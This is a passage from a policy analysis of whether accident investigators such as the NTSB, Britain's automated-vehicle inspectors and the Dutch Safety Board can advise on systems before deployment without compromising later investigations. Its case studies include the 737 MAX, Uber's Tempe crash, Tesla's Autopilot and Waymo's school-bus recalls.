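The board sent the report to the FAA on September 26, 2019. Only the first of its seven recommendations was about the MAX. The FAA (2020) gave its position on each one when it cleared the aircraft to return to service on November 18, 2020.

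| What the NTSB asked the FAA to do | The FAA's position in November 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1. Make Boeing reassess the MAX, considering every alert that a failure could set off, and change the design, procedures or training where needed | It had reviewed the new safety assessment and evaluated the revised procedures and training |
| 2. Require the same for all other large aircraft certified in the US | It was still developing a plan |
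| 3. Tell foreign regulators about the second recommendation and encourage them to consider it | It gave the same answer |
| 4 and 5. Develop ways to test assumptions about pilots' responses, then write them into the certification rules | It would consider them in a wider plan for research and possible rule changes |
| 6 and 7. Develop standards for systems that show pilots which failure matters most, then require such systems | It gave the same answer |

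The FAA had therefore acted on the system-specific recommendation and postponed the six general ones. It probably acted on the specific one sooner because it had to make a decision about the MAX.

Even the first recommendation was narrower than a review of the aircraft. The NTSB noted that Boeing had developed new MCAS software but did not say whether it was good enough. The board told the FAA what the safety assessment had to examine and left the conclusion to Boeing and the FAA. If MCAS failed again, critics could ask whether the board had missed something, but they could not say it had declared the redesign safe.

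The board has since investigated another MAX accident, in which a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 over Oregon in January 2024. The cause was missing bolts, which were unrelated to the 2019 advice, so the board did not have to judge its own advice.

### Who decided on the aircraft's return

The FAA made the decision for the United States, and foreign regulators made their own. More than 40 FAA staff worked full-time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours in total by the agency's count. That is roughly 30 years of work for one person, and would be a heavy burden for a body the size of the NTSB. The FAA also approved all the MCAS changes itself, although its system allows it to delegate some approvals to Boeing staff.

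The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and cannot move the stabiliser so far that pilots lose control of the nose. Training also changed. An FAA board that evaluated an early version of the new software had decided that pilots did not need flight training, which includes simulator time, but in September 2020 the FAA and the regulators of Brazil, Canada and the European Union concluded that they did. These changes are in line with the NTSB's first recommendation, but Boeing had started on the software before the NTSB reported, and other reviewers were asking for similar changes.

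One of those reviewers was the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA set up to examine the original certification. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, led the panel, whose 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), appeared two weeks after the NTSB's recommendations. Shepardson and Freed (2019) reported in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* that the panel found the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". The panel recommended that regulators assess every change to an existing design for its effect on the whole aircraft, including the crew. Hart's role is also a useful precedent, because he brought an investigator's experience to the review without committing the NTSB to its conclusions.

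A third group, the Technical Advisory Board, reviewed Boeing's redesign. Its members were FAA specialists who had not worked on the original certification and experts from the US Air Force, NASA and a federal transport research centre. They gave Boeing and the FAA 11 tasks to complete before the aircraft returned to service. One task was to address a possible flight computer failure found in simulator testing, and Boeing added monitors to detect it. The board's work was the closest thing in the MAX case to a system-specific review before release. The FAA did not list the NTSB among the participants, so the people who reviewed the redesign were not those who would investigate any later failure.

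The FAA's tests of one proposal show how much work such a review can take. The agency considered letting pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. Its crews ran 42 simulator tests and found that pilots could not reach the breaker with their harnesses properly fastened, and that reaching for it took too much attention away from flying. Pulling the wrong breaker could also create new hazards. The FAA rejected the idea. An investigator could easily have pointed out that false alarms distract pilots, but would have needed similar tests to know whether this remedy was safe.

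### The 2020 certification law

Congress adopted part of the NTSB's general advice in December 2020, when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act required the FAA to write rules under which manufacturers must assess the safety of significant changes to existing airliners using realistic pilot response times. The board had also asked for a reassessment of aircraft already certified.

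The Act also barred the FAA from certifying an airliner after the end of 2022 unless its alerting system helped the crew decide what to deal with first. This largely matched the board's last recommendation. But the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still awaiting approval as the deadline approached, and Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if all versions of the 737 had similar cockpits. In December 2022 Congress exempted the two versions, and in return required the MAX fleet to get an extra check on the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall warnings. The second requirement addressed the problem that the FAA had been unwilling to solve with a circuit breaker.

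The international panel, congressional investigators and the victims' families had also pressed for reform, so the NTSB cannot take sole credit for the law. But Congress made parts of the board's advice binding and later relaxed one of those requirements, and the board did not have to make either decision.

### The dispute over Ethiopia's report

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* on December 23, 2022. It concluded that the most probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, which a false sensor reading had triggered. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* noted that all ten of the report's contributing factors concerned Boeing. The head of the investigation, Amdeye Ayalew, blamed Boeing for failing to disclose the problems with MCAS "early and attentively",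 according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022).

The Ethiopian investigators mostly defended the pilots. In the analysis reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, they stressed that the crew faced contradictory warnings and had trained according to Boeing's guidelines. The engines stayed at take-off power because the false reading had also disrupted the automatic throttle, which gave no warning. In simulator tests, the manual wheel was extremely hard to turn at both 220 and 340 knots. The investigators therefore did not accept that excessive speed had prevented the crew from recovering.

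The NTSB agreed with Ethiopia about the role of MCAS but thought Ethiopia's report paid too little attention to human performance. In comments sent to Ethiopia in March 2022, it wrote that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by managing the event according to the procedures of the time. They also disagreed about why the sensor had failed. Ethiopia blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, whereas the NTSB (2023) said that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor and broken off its vane. The NTSB added that Ethiopia's report left out the evidence of this impact.

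France's BEA took the NTSB's side on both points. It listed the crew's failure to follow two procedures before MCAS first activated, and their failure to reduce power, as contributing factors. It also criticised the airline for sending out the new MCAS instructions only through an electronic document system, which could not show whether pilots had understood them. Ethiopia had chosen the BEA to read the flight recorders partly to keep that work independent of Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). This makes the BEA's support valuable to the NTSB, but the two had worked together throughout. The tests pointing to a bird also came from the sensor's manufacturer, which had a stake in the result. Ethiopia had a conflict of interest too, because its investigation bureau answers to the transport ministry and the state owns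 the airline.

The disagreement became public because of how Ethiopia handled the comments. The NTSB and the BEA had asked Ethiopia to append their comments to the report, as Annex 13 allows. The NTSB (2022) said that Ethiopia had instead linked to an outdated version, so the board published the current one itself. The final report also contained material that the board had not seen in draft. Homendy, by then the board's chair, called it "unprecedented" that the board had no chance to review this material, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023).

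These objections overlap somewhat with the 2019 report, since both concern how pilots respond to a confusing failure. The NTSB criticised Boeing in 2019 for assuming that crews would respond well, then criticised Ethiopia in 2022 for not examining closely enough why this crew had responded badly. The two positions are compatible, because a manufacturer should allow for mistakes and an investigator should still try to explain them. The board had also left the pilots' actions out of its 2019 analysis and had not said why the sensor failed, so it had no published position to defend on either of the main points in dispute.

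Ethiopia accepted much of what the NTSB had published in 2019. One of the contributing factors Ethiopia listed, on the alerts that Boeing had not evaluated, repeats the NTSB's wording almost exactly. Ethiopia's interim report had already reused a passage on the simulator tests, which AVweb's *Boeing Faulted, Not the Pilots* quotes. This is good evidence that the early advice was credible, but an investigator that publishes early can also influence an inquiry led by somebody else. If the two later agree, they may not have reached their conclusions independently.

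The concern about the NTSB's intervention was that it might help Boeing, not that the board had given advice earlier. Javier de Luis, an MIT aerospace professor whose sister died in the Ethiopian crash, feared that the public would now blame the pilots or a bird instead of Boeing. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, defended the board's conclusions and called Ethiopia's report "deeply flawed", but acknowledged that the board was "somewhat compelled" to consider the views of an American manufacturer. If the 2019 report had biased the board, it would more likely have been against Boeing, whose assumptions the board had criticised.

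## Automated cars in the United States and Britain

An airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, so in the MAX case the NTSB was advising a regulator that already had a decision to make. American federal law has no such step for cars. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a new model meets the safety standards, which do not cover how well a computer drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, mostly acts after cars are on the road, by investigating defects and ordering recalls.

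The NTSB's main advice on driverless cars was that somebody should check them before they go on public roads. Britain has since passed a law that requires such a check and keeps no-blame investigation separate from it.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with an automated driving system that was still under development. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed, but she was looking at her phone.

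The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system did. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had also added a one-second delay before any emergency response, and this delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

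The board found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, which had left the company without adequate risk assessment, supervision of its operators or measures against automation complacency. This is the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg was impaired and crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department had not overseen the testing properly.

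Uber's test cars had already been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but one car had driven into a bollard in a cycle lane. Arizona's authorities told the investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies testing there. Information about the near misses and small failures that an aviation investigator would want to study therefore stayed within Uber.

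### A review that somebody else would carry out

In December 2019 the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to require anyone testing a developmental driving system on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, a report explaining how the company is managing the risks. The board also asked NHTSA to evaluate whether the plans in these reports contained appropriate safeguards, including ways to check that the human operator was paying attention. It asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test, and to have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit.

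Together these recommendations would have created a system-specific review before each test programme. NHTSA and the states would have done the reviewing without the NTSB, which would have remained free to criticise them if a car they had passed then killed somebody. The NTSB would still, to some extent, have been reviewing its own work, because it had designed the process, but it would not have been defending its own verdict on a particular car.

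NHTSA already invited companies to publish self-assessments on 12 subjects, including cybersecurity and crashworthiness. Only 16 manufacturers had done so by the board's public meeting on Tempe in November 2019. Ensar Becic, one of the board's investigators, said that some of the assessments were detailed while others "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). Jennifer Homendy, then a member of the board, suggested changing the title of NHTSA's guidance from *A Vision for Safety* to "A Vision For Lax Safety".

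NHTSA said that day that it would carefully review the recommendations and that every vehicle on the road needed "a fully attentive operator at all times" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019). This was true, but it missed the board's point that people are bad at staying attentive in a car that seems to be driving itself.

The formal reply came in March 2020, within the ninety days the law allows. In it, NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports compulsory, mainly because developers had not agreed on how to judge such information from a safety perspective. It called voluntary disclosure the best and quickest way to advance transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider the recommendations once there was more consensus. It asked the board to classify its reply as acceptable.

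The board did not agree. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a list of its open recommendations updated in April 2026, rates NHTSA's response to both as unacceptable. The list still shows the two recommendations to Arizona as awaiting a response, more than six years after the board sent them. In April 2024, the board closed its recommendation that Uber finish building a safety management system, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. By then, another developer had bought Uber's self-driving division.

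NHTSA had a reasonable objection to evaluating the reports, since an evaluator without agreed criteria may end up approving whatever is well written. Its case against collecting them was weaker, because a compulsory report would at least have shown the regulator how Uber planned to keep its operators alert, even if nobody could yet judge the plan. The Eno Center for Transportation, a research group in Washington, also points out that federal agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of a safety regulation, while the NTSB need not do so for a recommendation. Many of the department's refusals relate to cost. An investigator can therefore recommend something sensible that the regulator would struggle to justify under its own procedures.

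NHTSA thanked the board for its analysis and said it shared the concern about testing on public roads, but it did not do what the board wanted. Nothing in the exchange suggests that NHTSA thought the board was biased.

NHTSA has since moved towards rules of its own. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would seek comments on which "behavioral competencies" a driverless car should have and on tests to measure them (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). He hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Such tests would be more demanding than a written self-assessment and would address NHTSA's objection from 2020. But the NTSB was concerned about cars still under development, which a standard for finished vehicles would not necessarily cover. The same programme also removes older requirements, such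 as brake pedals in cars that no human will drive.

### The dispute with Tesla

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X steered itself into a concrete barrier on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver, Walter Huang. The car was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs constant human supervision. Tesla joined the NTSB's inquiry as a party, which barred it from publishing investigative information without the board's agreement.

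Tesla broke that rule within days. It announced that the car had detected no hands on the wheel for six seconds before the crash, and later said the accident could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention. On April 12, 2018, the board removed Tesla from the inquiry. Tesla replied that it had already decided to leave because the agreement stopped it from releasing information about Autopilot to the public. It also accused the board of caring more about headlines than about safety.

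The board finished its report in February 2020. It found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. It also found that Tesla's method of checking whether drivers were paying attention was ineffective. Tesla had been right that Huang was not watching the road, but it had left out the car's part in the crash. The episode illustrates why investigators stop parties from releasing selected facts early.

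The board then began to comment on a Tesla product that it had not investigated. Tesla was letting selected customers try a system called Full Self-Driving on city streets, although drivers still had to supervise it. In February 2021, when NHTSA was seeking views on possible rules for automated driving, the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) objected that Tesla was testing the system on public roads with little oversight. The board based most of its comments on six completed crash investigations, so its general advice had a good deal of evidence behind it, but it also criticized one product by name.

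Homendy became the board's chair that August. In September she told The Wall Street Journal that the name "Full Self-Driving" was "misleading and irresponsible", and that Tesla should deal with basic safety problems before expanding the system. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter with a link to her Wikipedia page. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*, Tesla said that both systems only assist the driver, cannot drive the car themselves despite their names, and require drivers to pay attention.

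In October Homendy wrote to Musk about Tesla's failure to reply officially to recommendations the board had made after a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida. The board had asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers better. The other five had described what they would do.

Homendy's remarks about the name are the clearest case of prejudgment in the NTSB's work on cars. She headed an investigating agency and used the language of blame about a single product. If a driver who had misunderstood the name later died, Tesla could plausibly say that the board's chair had already decided the cause.

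It is hard to show that her remarks damaged any inquiry, though. Tesla had ignored the 2017 recommendations and quarrelled with the board over Mountain View years before she made them, so the poor relationship needs another explanation. The best evidence against bias is the board's investigation of a crash in Spring, Texas, in April 2021, in which two men died in a Tesla. Local police had said that nobody was in the driver's seat, and the crash became a well-known example of the supposed dangers of Autopilot. In February 2023, under Homendy, the board concluded that the driver had been at the wheel, that he was speeding and impaired by alcohol and medication, and that Autopilot was not to blame.

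The board criticised Uber's safety culture far more severely than it had criticised Tesla's choice of name, but it also praised Uber's transparency during the inquiry, according to a report carried by Nation Thailand. Uber's head of safety expressed regret, and the company had improved operator training and set up an independent safety review board. Uber had stopped testing after the crash and needed public trust to resume, whereas Tesla was selling its system to customers throughout. These commercial positions probably explain the companies' behaviour better than the board's comments do.

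An uncooperative carmaker can withhold only so much, because modern cars record much of what they do and the board can subpoena the data. But nobody outside Tesla knows what its engineers might have volunteered if the company had been on better terms with the board. Tesla conceded at least part of Homendy's point in 2024, when it added "Supervised" to the product's name.

### School buses and Waymo

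Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States. The board's experience with Waymo raises the less obvious problem of an adviser being proved right.

In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to check how well developers' self-assessments dealt with school buses, which other traffic must not pass while children are getting on or off. NHTSA was not evaluating the assessments, and the NTSB also rates NHTSA's response to this recommendation as unacceptable. Waymo's cars later repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, and in 2025 the company recalled its software to correct the fault. In January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation into such cases in Austin, Texas.

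The correction may not have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened its own inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Chen (2026) explains in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the agency wants to find out whether the 2025 recall worked. If Waymo could not fix the problem after months of attention, a paragraph about school buses in a self-assessment would probably not have prevented it. But the paragraph might have led NHTSA to ask for a test, which nobody outside the company appears to have done.

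The NTSB is now investigating a failure of the kind it warned about. An investigator reviewing its own advice is usually tempted to play down its mistakes, but one that gave a correct warning also has a stake in the result. The board could try to vindicate itself by giving too much weight to the regulator's refusal of its advice. This risk is fairly small, because the warning was general and the board had said nothing about Waymo's software.

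Most of the pressure on Waymo has come from regulators. In November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways. Days later, the company issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The NTSB's April list of key recommendations includes none addressed to Waymo.

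The new 2026 recommendations on that list concern cars that still need a driver. They draw on crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia involving Ford's BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed. The board found that Ford had no way to learn about crashes that it was supposed to report to NHTSA. It asked NHTSA to require cars with such systems to notify the manufacturer of a crash automatically, record what the system was doing, and monitor the driver's attention more closely. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds.

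The board also asked Ford to change BlueCruise in new vehicles so that it works only with automatic emergency braking switched on and limits how far drivers can exceed the speed limit. This is system-specific advice about cars Ford has not yet built, but it should be uncontroversial because it follows from finished investigations of the same product. The board asked for less in its remarks about Full Self-Driving, but it also had less evidence to support them.

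### How Britain divides the work

Britain reviewed how the law should treat driverless cars before it had many of them. The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on law reform, spent four years on the review and made 75 recommendations in January 2022. In response, the UK Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

The Act separates three jobs that follow one another in a vehicle's life.

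| | Authorisation | Regulation in use | Incident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the vehicle drive itself safely and legally? | Is the company still meeting its obligations? | What caused this incident, and how can others be prevented? |
| Who does it | The Secretary of State for Transport | The Secretary of State, through a separate scheme | Inspectors appointed by the Secretary of State |
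| Powers | Grant or refuse authorisation | Order changes, impose fines, suspend or withdraw authorisation | Compel evidence and make non-binding recommendations |

A vehicle can be authorised only if a company answers for how it drives. The Secretary of State judges the vehicle against a published statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey.

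The Law Commissions wanted an independent unit to investigate serious, complex and high-profile collisions, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). They preferred aviation's no-blame approach to a system built around prosecuting drivers. That approach matters more under the Act, because a person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. Police looking for a guilty driver would often find none, and could close their inquiry without anyone learning what had gone wrong in the software. The regulator would look further, but its purpose is to decide whether to impose a sanction.

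Inspectors may investigate any incident involving an authorised vehicle that caused or could have caused harm, including near misses and events on private land that could lead to an incident on a road. They must not express an opinion on blame, but they may report facts from which a reader could infer it. The department's example is a report stating that a driver did not brake until five metres before a collision.

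The separation is less complete than it appears in the table, because all three jobs come under one minister. The inspectors are civil servants, and the Secretary of State sets the terms of their posts and receives their findings. Regulations may also determine when a report is published and when it "must or must not make a recommendation". If an inspector found that the department had authorised an unsafe car, the report would go to the minister in whose name the car was authorised.

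The government responds that Britain's air, marine and rail accident investigators also sit inside the Department for Transport, as independent units. They have a good reputation, so the arrangement can work. But a separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates British aviation, whereas the department will authorise driverless cars itself. In 1974, the US Congress decided that an investigator in this position had to be completely separate from its department.

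### Keeping the evidence apart

British inspectors will have strong powers, although their investigations are "no-blame". They will be able to demand documents and data, search premises with a warrant, and interview a witness before the police do, even if the witness is a criminal suspect. Anyone who obstructs or knowingly misleads them could go to prison for up to two years.

People can be required to answer an inspector's questions, but the Act makes it an offence to disclose information that an inspector has obtained, or to use it for another purpose, unless the law authorises this. The government also promises a "data-sharing firewall" in the Department for Transport's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. The firewall will stop the regulator from requesting or obtaining the inspectors' evidence. The inspectors, however, may use data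 that the regulator or the authorising officials already hold, so that companies don't have to answer the same questions twice.

Before authorisation, British law relies on punishment to make companies candid. A company commits a crime if it gives false or misleading safety information or withholds information it had to provide. The offence is more serious if the missing facts would have revealed a heightened risk of an incident that later killed or seriously injured someone, and senior managers can be personally liable. After an incident, the law instead encourages candour by protecting what people tell inspectors. An engineer who explains to an inspector why a car failed may reveal that the employer misled the officials who authorised it, and the firewall will protect that testimony.

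A body that reviewed vehicles before release and investigated them afterwards would have to apply both systems to the same engineers. Britain avoids this by giving the two jobs to different people. The weakness is that Parliament left much of the protection to later regulations, which can authorise further disclosure and determine whether the evidence is admissible in court. In December 2025 the department was still asking which purposes might justify disclosure. Until it decides, a company's lawyers would be sensible to advise caution.

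### What inspectors may say in advance

The Act allows the inspectors to do more than investigate individual incidents. They may look for patterns across several incidents, publish information about the safety of automated vehicles, and assist "any other person", with or without charge, in doing anything the inspectors think would help to reduce the risks.

General advice clearly fits this wording. The government expects inspectors to make recommendations about design, technical standards and regulation, and it has asked how lessons from their investigations could improve approval and authorisation. Such advice would resemble the NTSB's advice to NHTSA after the Tempe crash, but the NTSB could only ask for a review to be created, and Britain has already created one.

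The Act is less clear about whether inspectors can advise on a specific system. Their main purpose concerns harm from authorised vehicles, and a car awaiting authorisation is not yet an authorised vehicle. But an inspector could argue that helping officials assess the car would prevent such harm later, and nothing in the Act plainly forbids this. Read literally, the Act would even let an inspector charge a manufacturer for advice on a car that the inspector might later have to investigate. The Secretary of State can restrict these activities by regulation, and a ban on paid advice about a named vehicle would be an obvious first restriction.

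### Progress by late 2026

None of this has yet been tested in a real crash. The Department for Transport expects the full framework to be complete in the second half of 2027, according to its *Road Safety Strategy*. The government consulted on its draft safety principles between June and September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), and the Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until the final version takes effect.

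Driverless services can start sooner. Since spring 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to run commercial pilots without a safety driver, under a scheme described in the government's guidance for emergency services, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). A pilot vehicle can carry passengers under a permit without being authorised, but the inspectors' powers cover only vehicles that are or have been authorised. On the Act's wording, a British equivalent of the Tempe crash, in which a test car killed a pedestrian, would fall outside the inspectors' remit.

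The planned Road Safety Investigation Branch might not fill the gap. It will cover road collisions of every kind. There are too many for it to attend every scene, so the department wants it to search for patterns in linked police, vehicle and health data. Much of its work will resemble a continuous safety study. The strategy's plan for the branch does not mention automated vehicles. According to the plan, the branch's evidence will inform "enforcement strategies", an odd task for a no-blame body, although statistics about thousands of crashes are much less likely to incriminate anyone than a witness statement about a single crash.

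The British government does not insist on separating investigators from regulators in every sector. It has been designing a firewall between the investigator and the regulator of driverless cars, but over the same period it has been planning to move the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients in England, into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and care services. The investigator would remain a distinct unit within the commission, and the health department expects its purpose to stay the same.

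## The Dutch Safety Board

Britain has separate investigators for air, sea, rail and health care. The Netherlands gives nearly all of this work to one body, the Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid), which also covers industry, construction and the armed forces. The Board's *For safety* (2023) describes the aim of every investigation as learning lessons that improve safety.

The Dutch Safety Board has three permanent board members, seven associate members and about 80 staff, according to *Evaluatie Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid* (Schelfhout, de Craen and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation for the Dutch justice ministry. About 95 percent of its investigations involve ships or aircraft, and many are short inquiries required by law. Its few large studies are more relevant to advising on AI before deployment, because some deal with dangers that had caused little harm at the time.

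### What the board may investigate

The Dutch parliament wanted a single permanent investigator partly because of two disasters, a fireworks explosion in Enschede in 2000 and a café fire in Volendam a few months later. The government had set up a temporary committee for each. The Dutch Safety Board started work in 2005 under its founding act, the *Rijkswet Onderzoeksraad voor veiligheid* (2004).

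The act allows the board to investigate an "occurrence", which is an event that causes death, injury, or damage to property or the environment, or creates a danger of these. The definition excludes riots, law enforcement and military operations in wartime. The board may study one occurrence or a category of them, but only to prevent future occurrences or limit their consequences. It decides for itself what to investigate, apart from the compulsory cases. A minister can request an inquiry but can forbid one only for overriding reasons of national security or the international legal order.

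The act therefore requires an event but not harm. The government's explanatory memorandum, in the Tweede Kamer's *Instelling van een Onderzoeksraad voor veiligheid* (2002), gives near misses as the main example of a harmless occurrence. It says that the board's work is always linked to one or more specific occurrences, even when the board studies a category of occurrences. The board's task does not include advising ministers on their policies in general or on their plans. Government inspectorates, by contrast, may start an inquiry when nothing has happened.

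On the more natural reading of the wording, the board can study past accidents and near misses and then recommend rules for products that nobody has built yet, but it cannot review a new product before something has gone wrong with it. A lawyer could argue that putting an unsafe product on sale is itself an event that creates danger. The wording might just allow this, but it isn't what the memorandum describes.

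In practice the board interprets its remit more loosely. Schelfhout and colleagues write that it may choose a theme on its own initiative, including dangers that develop gradually. In 2023, for example, it reported on how well the authorities protected people living near a steelworks, a chemical plant and an asphalt factory from long-term emissions, which are hard to date as a single occurrence.

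### Limits on using its work

The act protects evidence more strongly than the international aviation rules do. Courts may not use statements made to the board as evidence, and authorities may not base a penalty or other administrative measure on them, unless the person who made them agrees. The same ban covers documents the board wrote.

This would make it awkward for the board to review a product before release. If the board found a new car unsafe, the vehicle authority probably could not rely on the board's report to refuse approval, assuming a refusal counts as an administrative measure. The authority would have to gather its own evidence. General advice on the rules avoids this problem because changing a rule does not penalise anyone.

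The act also deals with conflicts of interest, but only for individuals. Board members must step aside if they were involved "in any way" in the occurrence under investigation. Staff must report such involvement, and the board decides whether they may take part. The act has no such rule for an occurrence involving something the board itself had advised on.

Companies criticised in a draft report have four weeks to comment on it, but the board may withhold the recommendations until publication, which makes it harder for companies to lobby against them beforehand. After publication, public bodies have six months to respond, and the original act let them extend this twice, by three months each time. Companies originally had a year, but now generally have six months too.

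### Earthquakes in Groningen

The board published its 2015 report on Groningen after gas extraction had already done harm. Extraction had caused earthquakes in this northern province for years, and the strongest, near the village of Huizinge in 2012, damaged many houses. The economics minister, whose ministry had overseen the extraction, asked the board to investigate, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Gaswinning Groningen-veld* (2015).

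The board examined how far decision-makers had considered residents' safety since the gas field was discovered in 1959, and concluded that they had not taken it into account. Its recommendations included a more independent mines inspectorate. The advice concerned a specific gas field, but came only after the field had been producing gas for about fifty years.

The minister apologised about two weeks after the report appeared. Liesbeth van Tongeren, a member of parliament for the green party GroenLinks, thought this was too slow. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, she said he should have accepted all the recommendations immediately, as another minister had done after a chemical fire at Moerdijk. The cabinet replied formally on April 2, well before the six-month deadline. In that letter, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken said it had wanted an objective, independent assessment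 of how past decisions had dealt with residents' safety.

The case is good evidence of the board's independence, because a minister asked for the inquiry and the board then criticised decisions his ministry was responsible for. Gas extraction was continuing and stronger earthquakes were possible, so the recommendations also had to deal with what might happen next.

### Who is in control?

The board's 2019 report on automation in road traffic mainly concerned future risk, although it drew on real crashes. It covered driver-assistance systems, from simpler aids such as emergency braking and adaptive cruise control to Tesla's Autopilot. About half of new cars had such systems by then, according to NL Times' *Gov't, car industry too focused on self-driving cars, not enough on safety* (2019).

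The board worked on the study for two years. It drew on accident investigations, a literature review and discussions with experts, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Who's in control?* (2021), a summary on a European information site. This evidence is broader than a single crash would have provided, but it cannot show how often the systems cause or prevent accidents. The board accepted that automation can improve road safety, but was concerned that the industry and the authorities were not recognising or managing the new risks well enough.

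Some of those risks come from the driver's new role. *Who is in control?* (Berends, 2020), a presentation for the board, lists longer response times, reduced alertness and mistakes in operating the systems. Drivers also know little about what the systems can and cannot do, and advertisements and the media do not explain it adequately.

Other risks come from the way cars reach the market. In the European Union, a national authority must approve a new model before it goes on sale, a step the NTSB found missing in the United States. The Dutch board criticised this step as unsuited to the new technology. According to Connected Automated Driving, driver-assistance systems are often not fully mature when they go on sale, and manufacturers continue to develop them after approval. Pitane Blue, a transport news site, reports that the board thought government requirements fitted the current systems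 poorly and that too little was being learned from accidents.

An approval test of the car alone can miss the effects of later software changes and the danger from a driver who trusts the system too much. The board therefore wanted the approval rules to take more account of how people use these systems. It considered manufacturers primarily responsible for safe design. It also asked the Dutch infrastructure minister to put "human factors and responsible innovation" on the agenda of WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules. "Human factors" means how people behave when they use a machine.

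This was general advice on allowing cars on the road, and the board left the approval of particular cars to the vehicle authorities. Like the NTSB after the Tempe crash, it recommended a better check for others to carry out.

The Dutch government acted quickly on the recommendation about the UN. In February 2020 it submitted the report and a presentation to the UN working group on automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Who is in control?* (2020). Manufacturers did less. Two of their trade associations, the international OICA and the European ACEA, told the board they were willing to work on road safety in line with a UN resolution, but neither described any plans in detail, according to a letter on driver-assistance rules from ETSC and the board.

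Since 2024, a separate UN regulation has required driver-assistance systems to check that the driver remains engaged. This fits the board's advice, but regulators had many other reasons to write such a rule, including the American crashes, so the board's influence is unclear.

The letter is harder to reconcile with the board's independence than the report is. ETSC campaigns for stricter road-safety rules. When the report came out, ETSC named Tesla's Autopilot as an example of the new risks and called on the European Commission to urgently review how such systems are approved. ETSC also wants investigators to have had no part in the circumstances of an accident, and new approval rules would help shape those circumstances.

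The board had not vouched for any car, but a manufacturer under investigation could fairly ask why the investigator had joined a campaign group in pressing for stricter rules. The board could have made the same points in a letter of its own without raising that question.

### Vulnerable software

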